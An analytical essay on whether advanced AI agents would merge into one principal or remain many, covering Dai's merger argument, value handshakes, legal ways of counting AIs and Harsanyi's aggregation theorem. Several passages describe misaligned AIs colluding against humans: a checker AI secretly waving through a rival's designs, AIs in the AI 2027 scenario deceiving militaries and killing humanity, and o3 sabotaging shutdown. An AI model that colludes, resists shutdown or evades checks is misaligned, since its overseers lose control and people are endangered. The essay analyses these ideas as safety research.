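# Will advanced AI agents merge into one or remain many? The questions that decide it

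## What it means for AI agents to merge, trade or stay separate

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as booking a flight, keeping a warehouse stocked or writing a program. Today people set most of those goals and own the computers the agents run on. Later agents might run their own affairs, holding money and computing power, making plans that last for years, and meeting other agents with different goals. Some researchers expect such agents to merge voluntarily into one agent that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. Others expect many distinct agents to persist, trading and competing roughly as companies and countries do.

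In *trade or merge?*, a message to an early mailing list about superintelligent machines, Dai (2008) compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can sign contracts or become one company. Dai suggested that AIs face the same choice and may find merging much more attractive than companies do. To judge that suggestion, we need to know what would count as a merger. That isn't obvious, because AIs can copy themselves, split up and share parts in ways that companies and people can't.

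### Agents, principals and singletons

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the law of AI agents, uses a practical definition of agents: "entities or collections of entities that act to bring about" a fairly coherent set of goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying it behaves as if it did. Because the definition includes collections, several programs can make up one agent.

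A principal is an agent that sets its own goals and controls its own resources. A travel-booking assistant is an agent but not a principal, because the customer picks the destination and a company owns the hardware. (Lawyers use "principal" for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and Arbel and colleagues follow them. Here the word covers anyone, human or machine, who answers to nobody else for their goals.)

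A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Suppose a factory can make either paperclips or staples, and agent A scores paperclips at 10 and staples at 2. A plan with a 30% chance of paperclips and a 70% chance of staples is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 to A, and A prefers any plan with a higher score. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes the goals of a future advanced AI in these terms, as "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". Nobody can read such numbers off a current language model, whose goals emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memory. The utility function is an idealisation, but it is useful here because it lets us calculate a compromise between two sets of goals.

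In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

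A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. It could even be a moral code, provided that enough agents follow it and enforce it on the rest. People often use the word more narrowly, to mean one mind with one set of goals.

### Four arrangements between two agents

Suppose agent A owns the factory and agent B owns the steel. B scores staples at 6 and paperclips at 0. The two can end up in four arrangements, which differ in who holds the goals, the resources and the power to refuse.

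| Arrangement | Goals | Resources | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Each agent keeps its own | Each keeps its own and swaps some of them | Each can refuse any deal |
| Treaty with enforcement | Each keeps its own but accepts limits on how it pursues them | Each keeps its own, less the cost of enforcement | Each can refuse to sign; after that, breach brings a penalty |
| Merger into a successor | The successor pursues a combination of both | The successor holds everything | Each can refuse until the handover, and neither can afterwards |
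| Conquest | The winner's goals alone count | The winner holds everything | The loser has none |

If AI agents A and B trade or sign a treaty, they remain separate agents, each with its own goals. B might sell A steel for a share of A's output, and either can refuse the next sale. A treaty adds a way to penalize cheating, such as a court, a third AI with the power to punish, or a deposit that the cheater forfeits.

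Dai used "merging" to mean roughly that the two AIs create a third AI and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. This successor tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions. With equal weights, it scores paperclips at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and staples at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so it makes paperclips. With a weight of 0.4 on A's goals and 0.6 on B's, the scores become 4 and 4.4, so it makes staples. The two AIs therefore bargain only over the weights, and they have to do it before the handover.

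Conquest, like merger, leaves one principal, so we can't distinguish them by counting the agents that remain. They differ in whose goals survive, which is a matter of degree. A merger agreed to in place of conflict is called a value handshake. An agent that expects to lose a war may accept a weight of 0.05 for its goals in such a merger, which may be barely better than defeat.

Dai also described a way for agents to merge without creating a new AI. Agents that can rewrite themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that everyone does. Two such agents would still run on separate machines, but they would have nothing left to bargain about. Dai thought this process might stall when only two groups remained, since no outsider would be left to do the checking. If it succeeded, the agents would have merged in every respect except hardware,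 and the number of AIs would depend on whether one counts machines or utility functions.

### What counts as one AI

We rarely have to ask what counts as one person, because each body houses one mind, with one set of memories and usually one set of plans. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that this correspondence doesn't hold for AI systems and that plants are often a better guide than people. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah, growing from a single root system. Chopping down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each tree is in some sense an individual. But the whole grove is also, by some estimates, the largest single organism on Earth.

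The essay lists several things that "the AI" could refer to. It could be what a user talks to in one conversation, the trained model behind all the conversations, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It could also be the character itself, which is distinct from the model because one model can play many characters, and developers could probably recreate a character on a different model with enough data. Most broadly, all the leading AIs might count as one loose collective, since they have similar training data and designs.

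Philosophers have tried to choose among such candidates. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that the most physical answer, one AI per piece of hardware, works badly because successive steps of a single conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several unrelated conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, settles on the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin leave three candidates open: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all its conversations. They also accept that there may be no single clearly correct answer.

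Beckmann and Butlin ask where the minds are, partly because minds may deserve moral protection. A question about mergers needs a different test, as one of their examples shows. If one persona across many conversations is a single mind, then two instances of that mind might act against each other. They call this strange but not decisive. But it surely is decisive for the question of who could be a party to a bargain, because two things that fight over resources are two parties even if they count as one mind.

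An AI system can be an individual at three levels. The top level is the principal. Below it is the policy, a stable way of turning situations into actions, which a larger system might run for months with its own budget and some freedom of movement. The lowest level is the capability, a skill or body of knowledge that one system can load from another, much as programmers reuse a software library. The number of individuals can differ enormously from one level to another. A single AI principal could run specialists of every kind, just as one person's body contains nerve, liver and immune cells, each far more specialised than a free-living bacterium. Two rival principals could also share nearly all their capabilities, as competing firms use the same spreadsheet program.

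The remaining problem is telling where one principal stops and the next begins. Arbel and colleagues approach it through liability. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. One of the AIs involved gets into a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which. They distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties apply to something that will change its behaviour in response.

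Arbel and colleagues argue that a count of agents must follow the structure of their goals, using the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and sign over her assets to keep them from being seized. Only a penalty on both will deter them, so the law should treat the pair as one agent.

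This principle is persuasive but, as the article acknowledges, hard to apply. Goals are difficult to observe, and two AIs may behave alike while pursuing different ends. An agent's model, instructions and memory may also be replaced bit by bit until nothing of the original remains. The article proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which would own property and act only through a secure digital key. An AI that holds the key risks losing everything if it shares full control with an AI that has different goals, so it has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose the wrong AIs to share control with would run out of money. This forecast about incentives depends on AIs being reasonably good at judging one another's goals, or on competition weeding out those that aren't. Each A-corp would also have a human owner, so it would fall short of being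 a principal. The proposal still shows why the definition should include both goals and resources, since control over resources gives a collection of programs a reason to stay together as one agent.

### Copies, swarms and joint plans

A thousand copies of one model, each working for a different customer, share a single policy. They currently add no principals, because the customers set the tasks and the customers or the developer own the resources. If the copies came to hold resources of their own, the number of principals would depend on their goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine a copy that wants all the copies, itself included, to help their users and improve the lives of farm animals. It could hand full control to any exact duplicate without worry, so the thousand would amount to one principal. A copy that wants to do the helping *itself* has an indexical goal, which is a goal that refers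 to the agent who holds it. A thousand of those copies would be a thousand principals, each with a reason to keep its property from the others. Different instructions can also divide copies. One told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen may or may not have enough in common to cooperate.

Evidence on how current models treat their copies is limited. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted shutdown, resistance increased when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but the added words also make shutdown sound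 more final, which alone might explain the change.

Principals are easier to count in a swarm under one controller. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct such groups, defines an agent swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator plans the task, creates the subagents, coordinates them and combines their results. The subagents can run on different models, with different tools and roles, and many can work at the same time. These differences don't make them principals, because the orchestrator decides which subagents exist and what each of them does. The swarm therefore contains at most one principal, and none if the orchestrator works for a human. A subagent would count as a principal if it hid computing power from the orchestrator and used it for its own projects, but not if it merely had odd preferences.

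AIs are hardest to count when two of them always act on a joint plan, and some people think this case makes counting pointless. They argue that two AIs that can communicate are already one AI with a combined goal, because for any strategy the two would choose together, one can describe a single AI that would choose the same strategy. If a paperclip-making AI and a staple-making AI cooperate so well that each gets 60% of what it wants, then a single AI that values both results at that level would do exactly what the pair does. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell the difference.

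Two AIs that bargain with each other can be described as one AI while their plan holds, but the description can fail when circumstances change. Suppose A and B split a factory's output evenly because each expects an even chance of winning a fight between them. Then A invents a weapon that would let it win four fights out of five. If A is still a separate principal, it can reopen the bargain and demand more. If A and B had earlier handed everything to a successor that gave their goals fixed weights, the weapon would belong to the successor and the weights would stay the same. The one-AI description leaves out each side's power to refuse a deal, and so its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses. Building renegotiation into the imaginary single AI would repair the description, but the result would amount to two bargainers.

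A joint plan may also fail to match any single utility function. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is "irrational" by the same standards. They would then have a plan that both accept, but no combined goal in the sense of the weighted average above.

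*The Pando Problem* gives a better reason for blurring the distinction. In its example, a person holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard to start because whatever directs the right hand knows too much about what the left will do. AIs with similar training might predict one another nearly as well, and so coordinate without making a deal. The essay concludes that results in game theory depend heavily on whom we count as a player. But the hands also fail to fight because they belong to one person, who has no stake in which hand wins. Two AIs with separate budgets and different aims might predict each other's every move and still disagree about how to spend the money.

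Whether AI agents will merge is a question about how many principals remain, and the number of programs running has little bearing on it. Counting principals means asking whose goals decide what happens, who controls the resources, and who could still refuse. If one agent directs a billion specialised programs, consolidation is complete. A dozen AIs that run identical software but own separate property and keep their own aims are still a dozen principals, even under a treaty strong enough to count as a singleton.

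## The case for consolidation, premise by premise

The argument that separate AI principals would choose to become one began with the costs that companies face. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, which are the losses owners bear when managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai argued in 2008 that AIs could merge without taking on lasting agency costs. They could together build a successor that wants only the compromise they agreed on, so it would have no private interests to police. They would have to inspect it only once, while building it, and Dai expected this to be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

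Dai cautioned that the argument treats an AI as a maximiser, a picture Dai had criticised before. Some goals, such as answering certain philosophical questions, don't seem to fit that picture. Dai suggested that an AI could satisfy such goals first and then treat whatever remained as something to maximise. Such an AI would presumably merge late, after it had worked out what it wanted.

### How the idea developed

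The term "values handshake" comes from *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. In the story, a newly built superintelligence reasons that it is probably not the first in the universe and that an older one will crush it. It simulates the older one to negotiate a surrender, and learns that the older one had the same fear when it was new. The simulated elder describes two possible deals. In a values handshake, both AIs adopt the average of their value systems. Alternatively, the two stay separate, and the stronger leaves the weaker alone with its own star system. The younger AI promises to make one of these deals with every superintelligence it meets.

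*The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), an openly speculative April Fools' Day essay, gives the better-known version. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has four reasons not to fight. It might lose everything. It would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. It might win but be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. And a losing superintelligence might do something terrible out of spite or strategy, such as destroying the universe. Both AIs might also predict who would win, which would make the war pointless.

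If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with 60% probability, they can rewrite themselves as a single AI that aims for paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thought this better than a treaty giving each AI half the universe, because the merged AI could put every resource to its best use without trading and would present a united front to outsiders. (A 60–40 mix of products is not the same as weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two utility functions. A weighted sum can favour making only one product, as it did in the factory example.)

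Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew two practical conclusions. One concerned a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compared a future full of vastly superior robots to a foreign country where one plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property rights. Hanson argued that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions wouldn't need laws among themselves, so humans couldn't count on those laws for protection.

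Dai also concluded that corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work, seemingly can't merge with AIs that refuse human correction, because the merged successor would either accept correction or not. If merging is an important competitive advantage, corrigible AIs would lack it, so a safety method could leave an AI at a disadvantage even if it kept the AI as clever as its rivals.

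The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that in a world of twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity, the natural outcome is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because humans can't take part in deals that require reasoning reliably about a superintelligence's code. He added that once AIs are intelligent enough, a group of them can probably act as one agent, so attempts to set them against each other would fail.

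Yudkowsky's example is an AI that secretly wants staples and designs tiny machines for its human owners. The owners ask another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the designs through, if the checker can verify the commitment. Or it could hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs. Either plan would defeat the humans, but neither clearly requires a merger, because two AIs that split the universe and keep their own goals are still two principals. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore weaker than Dai's and could be true even if no AIs ever merge.

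### The merged AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, depicts a merger in one of its two endings. In this "race" ending, the leading American AI is Agent-5 and its Chinese rival is DeepCent-2. Both are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. Their goals differ, but in 2028 they agree to support one another's interests against the humans. Each persuades its country's military that the other country is preparing terrifying weapons, and both countries arm.

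In 2029 the two superintelligences propose a way out, which is to jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, that will replace them both. Its official goal is for both America and China to flourish. Under international monitoring, the two countries replace the chips running their old AIs with chips running the new one. In fact Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival. It expands its robot economy for about a year, then kills nearly all humans in 2030.

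This is a value handshake in nearly every detail. The scenario also explains why neither side cheats halfway. A side that backs out when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its opponent.

The scenario leaves the bargain between the two AIs vague. Agent-5 exists to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, whose goals are a messy collection of drives to do research, gain knowledge and preserve its own power. The final utopia mostly reflects Agent-4's goals. A footnote mentions that the Chinese AI's goals have a place in it too, but the writers skipped the details because they didn't seem important. Those details matter a great deal to the question of merger, because the two AIs would have bargained over how much weight each one's goals get.

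In the scenario's other ending, the American AI remains loyal to its makers. The American and Chinese AIs both survive and divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to the American side. This time they build Consensus-1 to enforce the division. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario written with the same group, has more companies in the race and ends in much the same way. An escaped American AI first joins a Chinese one in something the scenario compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through one company's operations. But when these two later bargain with a third AI, which is loyal to the United States, they claim separate shares. The Chinese AI gets 50% of space, and the other two get 25% each. Consensus-1 acts as the referee, and the three AIs go on pursuing their own goals.

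The 2026 scenario's writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations, and ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether the problems reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. The same caution applies to the earlier scenario, because Alexander was one of its authors. These stories work out the idea of a jointly built AI in detail, but they are not independent evidence for it. They also show a gap in the argument, because AIs that can build a trustworthy successor can also build a trustworthy referee and stay separate.

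### The argument as five premises

None of these writers laid the case out step by step. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Separate agents pay heavily for staying separate, whether they fight or trade.
2. There is a compromise goal that each agent prefers to what it can expect on its own.
3. Each agent can check that the successor will pursue that compromise.
4. Each agent cares about outcomes and not about who produces them.
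5. Agents that can merge outcompete agents that can't.

The conclusion is that the number of principals falls towards one. Premises 1 to 4 explain why two particular agents would merge. Premise 5 extends this to a whole population, including agents that are unable or unwilling to merge.

**Staying separate is wasteful.** One critic of Dai's 2019 post held that war happens only when the sides lack shared knowledge of who would win, so bargaining is the main obstacle to peace. Dai thought enforcement was the larger obstacle and gave an example. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with a probability of 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can attack anyway after losing the roll, and B's chance of being taken over rises from 0.9 to 0.99. B would therefore refuse to roll.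 A merger solves this because no separate A remains to break the agreement. A referee would solve it too, so the premise depends partly on how much two agents would still lose by staying separate and trading under good enforcement.

**A compromise exists.** Alexander's story assumes that most value systems aren't exact opposites, so averaging them leaves both sides better off than a gamble on survival. A reader, aphyer, objected that this depends on how much an agent values each additional unit of what it wants. An AI that values each additional paperclip as much as the last would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than half of it for certain.

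The objection is correct, but the gamble is better by only one part in 50,000, so the deal is better if war would destroy more than that fraction of the prize. If the shares match the odds of victory, as they do in the 60–40 example, the gamble has no advantage even if war destroys nothing. Disagreement about the odds is a more serious problem. If each side believes it has a 60% chance of winning, no division of the universe gives both what they expect from fighting, unless fighting would destroy enough to make up the difference. Whether two sets of goals can always be combined into one that both sides accept is a mathematical question, and the answer is less obvious than the story suggests.

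**Each agent can check the successor.** Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to verify than an old one makes this premise more plausible, but each party also needs to know that the other has handed over all its resources and hasn't kept a hidden data centre. They may have to inspect each other's goals too. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Dai accepted that AIs would probably need to look inside one another's neural networks to set the weights on their goals. An agent that can misrepresent what it wants may secure a better bargain, even if the successor carries out that bargain perfectly.

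Another reader pointed out that an AI that is superhuman at cooperating should also be superhuman at cheating. Dai replied that its partners would be superhuman at catching cheats. This reply shows that we can't infer dishonesty from intelligence, but it doesn't show whether AIs would improve faster at cheating or at catching cheats.

**Agents care only about outcomes.** An AI with an impersonal goal, such as wanting paperclips to exist, loses nothing when a successor makes them, unlike an AI that wants to make them itself. One participant in the 2019 discussion observed that humans highly value their own survival, status and experiences, which limits how far they will cooperate with a group. An AI without such interests would find cooperation easier.

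Noble families did something close to building a joint successor when they arranged marriages to avoid conflict, since a child of both families might inherit the estates and some of the values of each. In reply to a similar comparison with parenthood, Dai noted that people generally hand over resources to their children as late as possible, whereas merging AIs would do so as soon as they could. The delay suggests that people care a good deal about who is in charge. AIs might not, but nothing in the argument guarantees that they won't.

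**Agents that can merge win.** This premise can make up for failures elsewhere in the argument. One critic objected that an AI's goals may be stored in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the scores. If some AIs' goals were too entangled with the rest of their thinking for this, AIs with separable goals would merge and outcompete them. By the same reasoning, AIs that refuse to merge because they value their independence would gradually lose ground to those that merge.

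Competition of this kind takes time, and it leads to consolidation only if the agents that don't merge actually lose. An AI that can't merge could survive for a long time if its owners kept paying for it, if laws protected its property, or if it needed few resources to defend its territory against a larger rival. It could also join an alliance. If referees are nearly as good as successors, agents that refuse to merge may still get most of the benefits of merging.

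### Objections to the whole argument

Some critics doubt the general picture more than any single premise. Hanson told Dai that he found it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating. He argued that many factors besides goals affect coordination, and that even agents with identical values may coordinate badly. For example, two rescue teams may both want only to find a lost hiker and still search the same valley because their radios don't work.

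Dai found this puzzling, because most real-world coordination costs seemed to come from differences in values. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, monitoring, political infighting and empire building, and colleagues who wanted exactly the same things would have little reason for any of it. Dai also argued, more generally, that evolution produced human minds from a narrow range of possibilities. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will sooner or later explore a much wider range, which surely includes minds far better at coordinating than ours. Designers will look for those minds because coordination gives such an advantage. They might have to give up some coordination ability for other qualities, but Dai saw no reason to expect this by default.

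Better coordinators are probably possible, but they may not coordinate well enough to merge, because some of the factors Hanson had in mind may belong to the world and not to the minds in it. Messages take time to arrive, and knowledge is scattered among those in the right place to learn it. A merged AI spread across many sites would still face these problems, which would reduce what it gained by merging. It would still be a single principal, since no part of it would have goals or property of its own. Designers also have a strong reason to give up some of their AIs' ability to coordinate. Dai's own example of corrigible AIs shows that owners who want to keep control of their systems may have to build AIs that can't merge freely.

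Hanson has a different account of how agents with different values keep the peace. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he noted that humans once feared strangers for good reason but have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which let people live beside others who look, talk and act differently. He argued that others need to resemble us only enough to use the same methods. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he called it quite implausible that all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs with broadly human-level abilities or better) would naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition.

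Matthew Barnett, who summarised Dai's 2019 post for a newsletter on AI alignment, objected on historical grounds. Barnett starts by assuming that AI won't alter long-term trends, then adjusts for the evidence. Most technologies haven't disrupted centuries-old trends in conflict resolution. Cooperation has probably been increasing worldwide for a few hundred years, and Barnett expected AI to continue the increase gradually, because smarter agents will understand the benefits of cooperation better but won't gain that understanding all at once. Barnett considered the assumption of explicit utility functions the weakest part of Dai's case.

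Barnett also questioned whether cooperation always brings a competitive advantage. Animals that cooperated would avoid damaging fights over resources, but aggression evolved anyway, because an animal that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share does even better. Dai answered that the relevant kind of cooperation includes a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. A merger fits this description, since a party that has handed over everything can't free-ride afterwards. An agent outside the merger still could, for example by leaving the merged AI to protect everyone from a common threat.

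Barnett's expectation of gradual change is reasonable for the next few steps, but it doesn't settle where the trend leads. Cooperation could increase for centuries through better contracts and treaties without reducing the number of principals. It could also increase gradually until merging becomes possible, after which the number could fall quickly. Past trends in human cooperation are a poor guide here because Dai's case depends on AIs being able to do something humans have never been able to do.

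Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, drew the opposite lesson from history. Human hunter-gatherers must have seemed bafflingly good at coordinating to a tiger that pounced on one of them and then had to fight the whole band. Farmers must have seemed just as baffling to hunter-gatherers who raided a village and then faced a punitive expedition of thousands. European states fought each other constantly but still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas more or less peacefully among themselves. Kokotajlo expected AGIs to find a similar way to cut humans out of their deals, even while competing furiously with each other.

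The analogy supports Yudkowsky's claim that AIs would combine against outsiders, but it counts against merger. As one reader noticed, each of these groups coordinated well enough to overpower less organised groups but still failed to make peace within its own ranks. The European empires remained separate while dividing up continents and later fought two world wars. Kokotajlo speculated that AI conflicts might be gentler, with a beaten AI surrendering quickly and keeping a smaller share of influence, but he was much less confident of this than of the trend towards coordination. Such an AI might become part of a merger or survive as a minor power.

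Hanson questioned whether AIs would form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans, and Hanson replied that horses never built humans or put each one to work for a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary Atlantis whose people hire foreign workers but forbid themselves to learn foreign science. After three centuries the foreigners outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run the economy, and having started as servants does not stop them from taking over. This exchange is about whether humans would keep control. Even if Kokotajlo is right, the foreigners who take over Atlantis could still belong to a dozen rival nations.

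Dai himself thought that merging by self-rewriting might stall at two blocs, because no outsider would be left to check the rewrites. Building a successor avoids some of the difficulty, because both blocs can inspect it, but each still has to trust the other to hand over its resources. In *AI 2027*, the final two AIs manage this by replacing their chips in stages, but they have outside help in the form of international monitoring. If merging did stop at two, each bloc would combine the goals of many former principals, and the two might face each other indefinitely. That outcome would look little like a diverse society of competing agents.

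### What would decide it

Whether an acceptable compromise goal exists is largely a mathematical question. The benefit of merging over well-enforced trade depends on how much separate agents would still lose through bargaining and secrecy. If both answers favour merger, the rest of the argument depends mainly on four questions about what advanced agents will be like and how they will develop.

| Question | Premise it tests | What depends on the answer |
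|---|---|---|
| Can agents verify one another's goals? | Each agent can check that the successor will pursue the compromise | If deception keeps up with inspection, handing over everything is too risky |
| How fast do the leaders pull ahead? | Staying separate is costly for every party, and each prefers a compromise | A leader far enough ahead could win a conflict cheaply and would have little reason to bargain |
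| Does cognition reward size? | Agents that can merge outcompete those that can't | If large minds gain little over groups of smaller ones, independent agents can keep up |
| Do agents value remaining distinct? | Each agent cares about outcomes and not about who produces them | An agent that wants to do things itself gives up part of its goal by merging |

If some of these premises fail, consolidation could still happen by another route. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, Millidge (2025) used the term "AI monotheism" for the familiar story in which one AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than everything else, and contrasted it with an "AI polytheism" of many competing AIs. An AI that far ahead wouldn't need to verify anyone's goals or agree on any weights. The argument for voluntary merger applies to agents close enough in strength that each has something to fear from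 the others.

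## Whether two sets of goals can be combined into one both accept

The case for merger assumes that two agents can find a compromise goal that each prefers to what it can expect on its own. The main mathematical support for this assumption is a theorem about human societies. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what a group's preferences must look like if the group is as rational as its members and never overrules them when they all agree. He proved that such a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. With two members, the sum is

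U = w1·U1 + w2·U2

where U1 and U2 are the two utility functions and w1 and w2 are fixed weights. This is the compromise utility function that Dai proposed for a successor.

### Why a weighted sum looks like the right compromise

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how one AI could act for the whole of humanity, derives the weighted sum from three conditions:

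1. Every member maximises expected utility, and so does the AI that acts for them.
2. Whenever every member prefers option A to option B, the AI prefers A too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.
3. There is at least one pair of options that every member ranks the same way.

To see why other compromises fail, suppose two AIs want a fair successor, so they build it to maximise the utility of whichever of them does worse. The successor can choose a plan that gives each AI 4 for certain, or a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both AIs prefer the toss, because each expects 5 from it. But the successor scores either result of the toss at 0, because one AI gets nothing, so it picks the plan. A successor that gave the two AIs' utilities equal weight would score the toss at 5 and the plan at 4, and would choose the toss.

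If every rational alternative to a weighted sum can lead to a choice that both parties reject, two AIs designing a successor have a strong reason to use a weighted sum. Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment, because a utility function has no natural scale. If A doubles all its scores, halving A's weight leaves the successor's choices unchanged.

However, Harsanyi's theorem compares only the plans that the successor might follow, and doesn't compare merging with staying separate. A successor that gives A's goals all the weight and B's none never overrules a unanimous preference, but B would not agree to the merger. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that two nations would hardly agree to such a policy. A merger therefore also has to offer each side more than its outside option, which is what it could get without merging. The theorem also assumes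 that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain that Harsanyi's framework requires known, objective probabilities for every risk. Dai's 2008 message gives one example in which a weighted sum fails to beat the outside option and another in which the parties disagree about probabilities.

### When a weighted sum serves only one side

Dai imagined one AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another whose goal is to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

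Suppose a successor that controlled everything would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that one, or an 89% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that one instead. With equal weights, it scores the paperclip plan at 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and the staple plan at 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.445, so it makes only paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights to 0.49 for paperclips and 0.51 for staples changes the scores to 0.441 and 0.454. The successor then makes only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses. At one exact ratio of weights the successor is indifferent between the plans, but its goals give it no reason to give each side a fair chance.

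Both AIs would accept a successor that gave each of them roughly a 50% chance of success. But in standard decision theory a gamble is never worth more than its best possible result, so an expected-utility maximiser always values at least one of the two targets, if guaranteed, at least as much as an even chance of either. This case is behind Dai's remark that rational AIs might agree only to an "irrational" successor. Dai took it to mean that we may need a broader definition of rationality for agents that represent groups.

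A simpler solution is to use a lottery to decide which rational successor to build, as one participant proposed in the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. Another participant had described a pair of AIs similar to Dai's, each with a 30% chance of winning if they fought. In Dai's example, the AIs could toss a coin before the handover. If it lands heads, the successor puts all its weight on paperclips, and if tails, all its weight on staples. The paperclip AI then expects 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and the staple AI expects 0.445, both better than a 0.30 chance in a war. The successor is an ordinary maximiser because the coin is tossed before it is built.

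The parties can bargain over the coin's odds as they would have bargained over the weights, so the 60–40 value handshake could take the form of a 60–40 lottery for control of everything. The participant who had raised the problem found this unsatisfying because the AIs have to do all the work of choosing the odds, and the resulting successor doesn't embody their joint preferences. That is a fair complaint if we want a theory of what a rational group is, but it gives neither AI a reason to refuse, because each needs only to prefer the lottery to its outside option.

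Sometimes the AIs don't need to flip a coin. Dai's example depends on both AIs knowing in advance which target is easier to reach. If each thought the two targets were equally likely to turn out easier, a successor that gave their goals equal weight would already give each an even chance of getting its way.

How often AIs would need a lottery depends on what they can achieve together. Every available plan can be plotted as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The outer edge, called the Pareto frontier, consists of the plans that can't be improved for one AI without making the other worse off. Choosing weights sets the slope of a straight line, which is then moved outwards until it just touches the edge. If the edge bulges outwards, the line touches it at one point, and a small change in the weights moves that point a little. If the edge is straight,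 the line touches it either at a corner or along its whole length.

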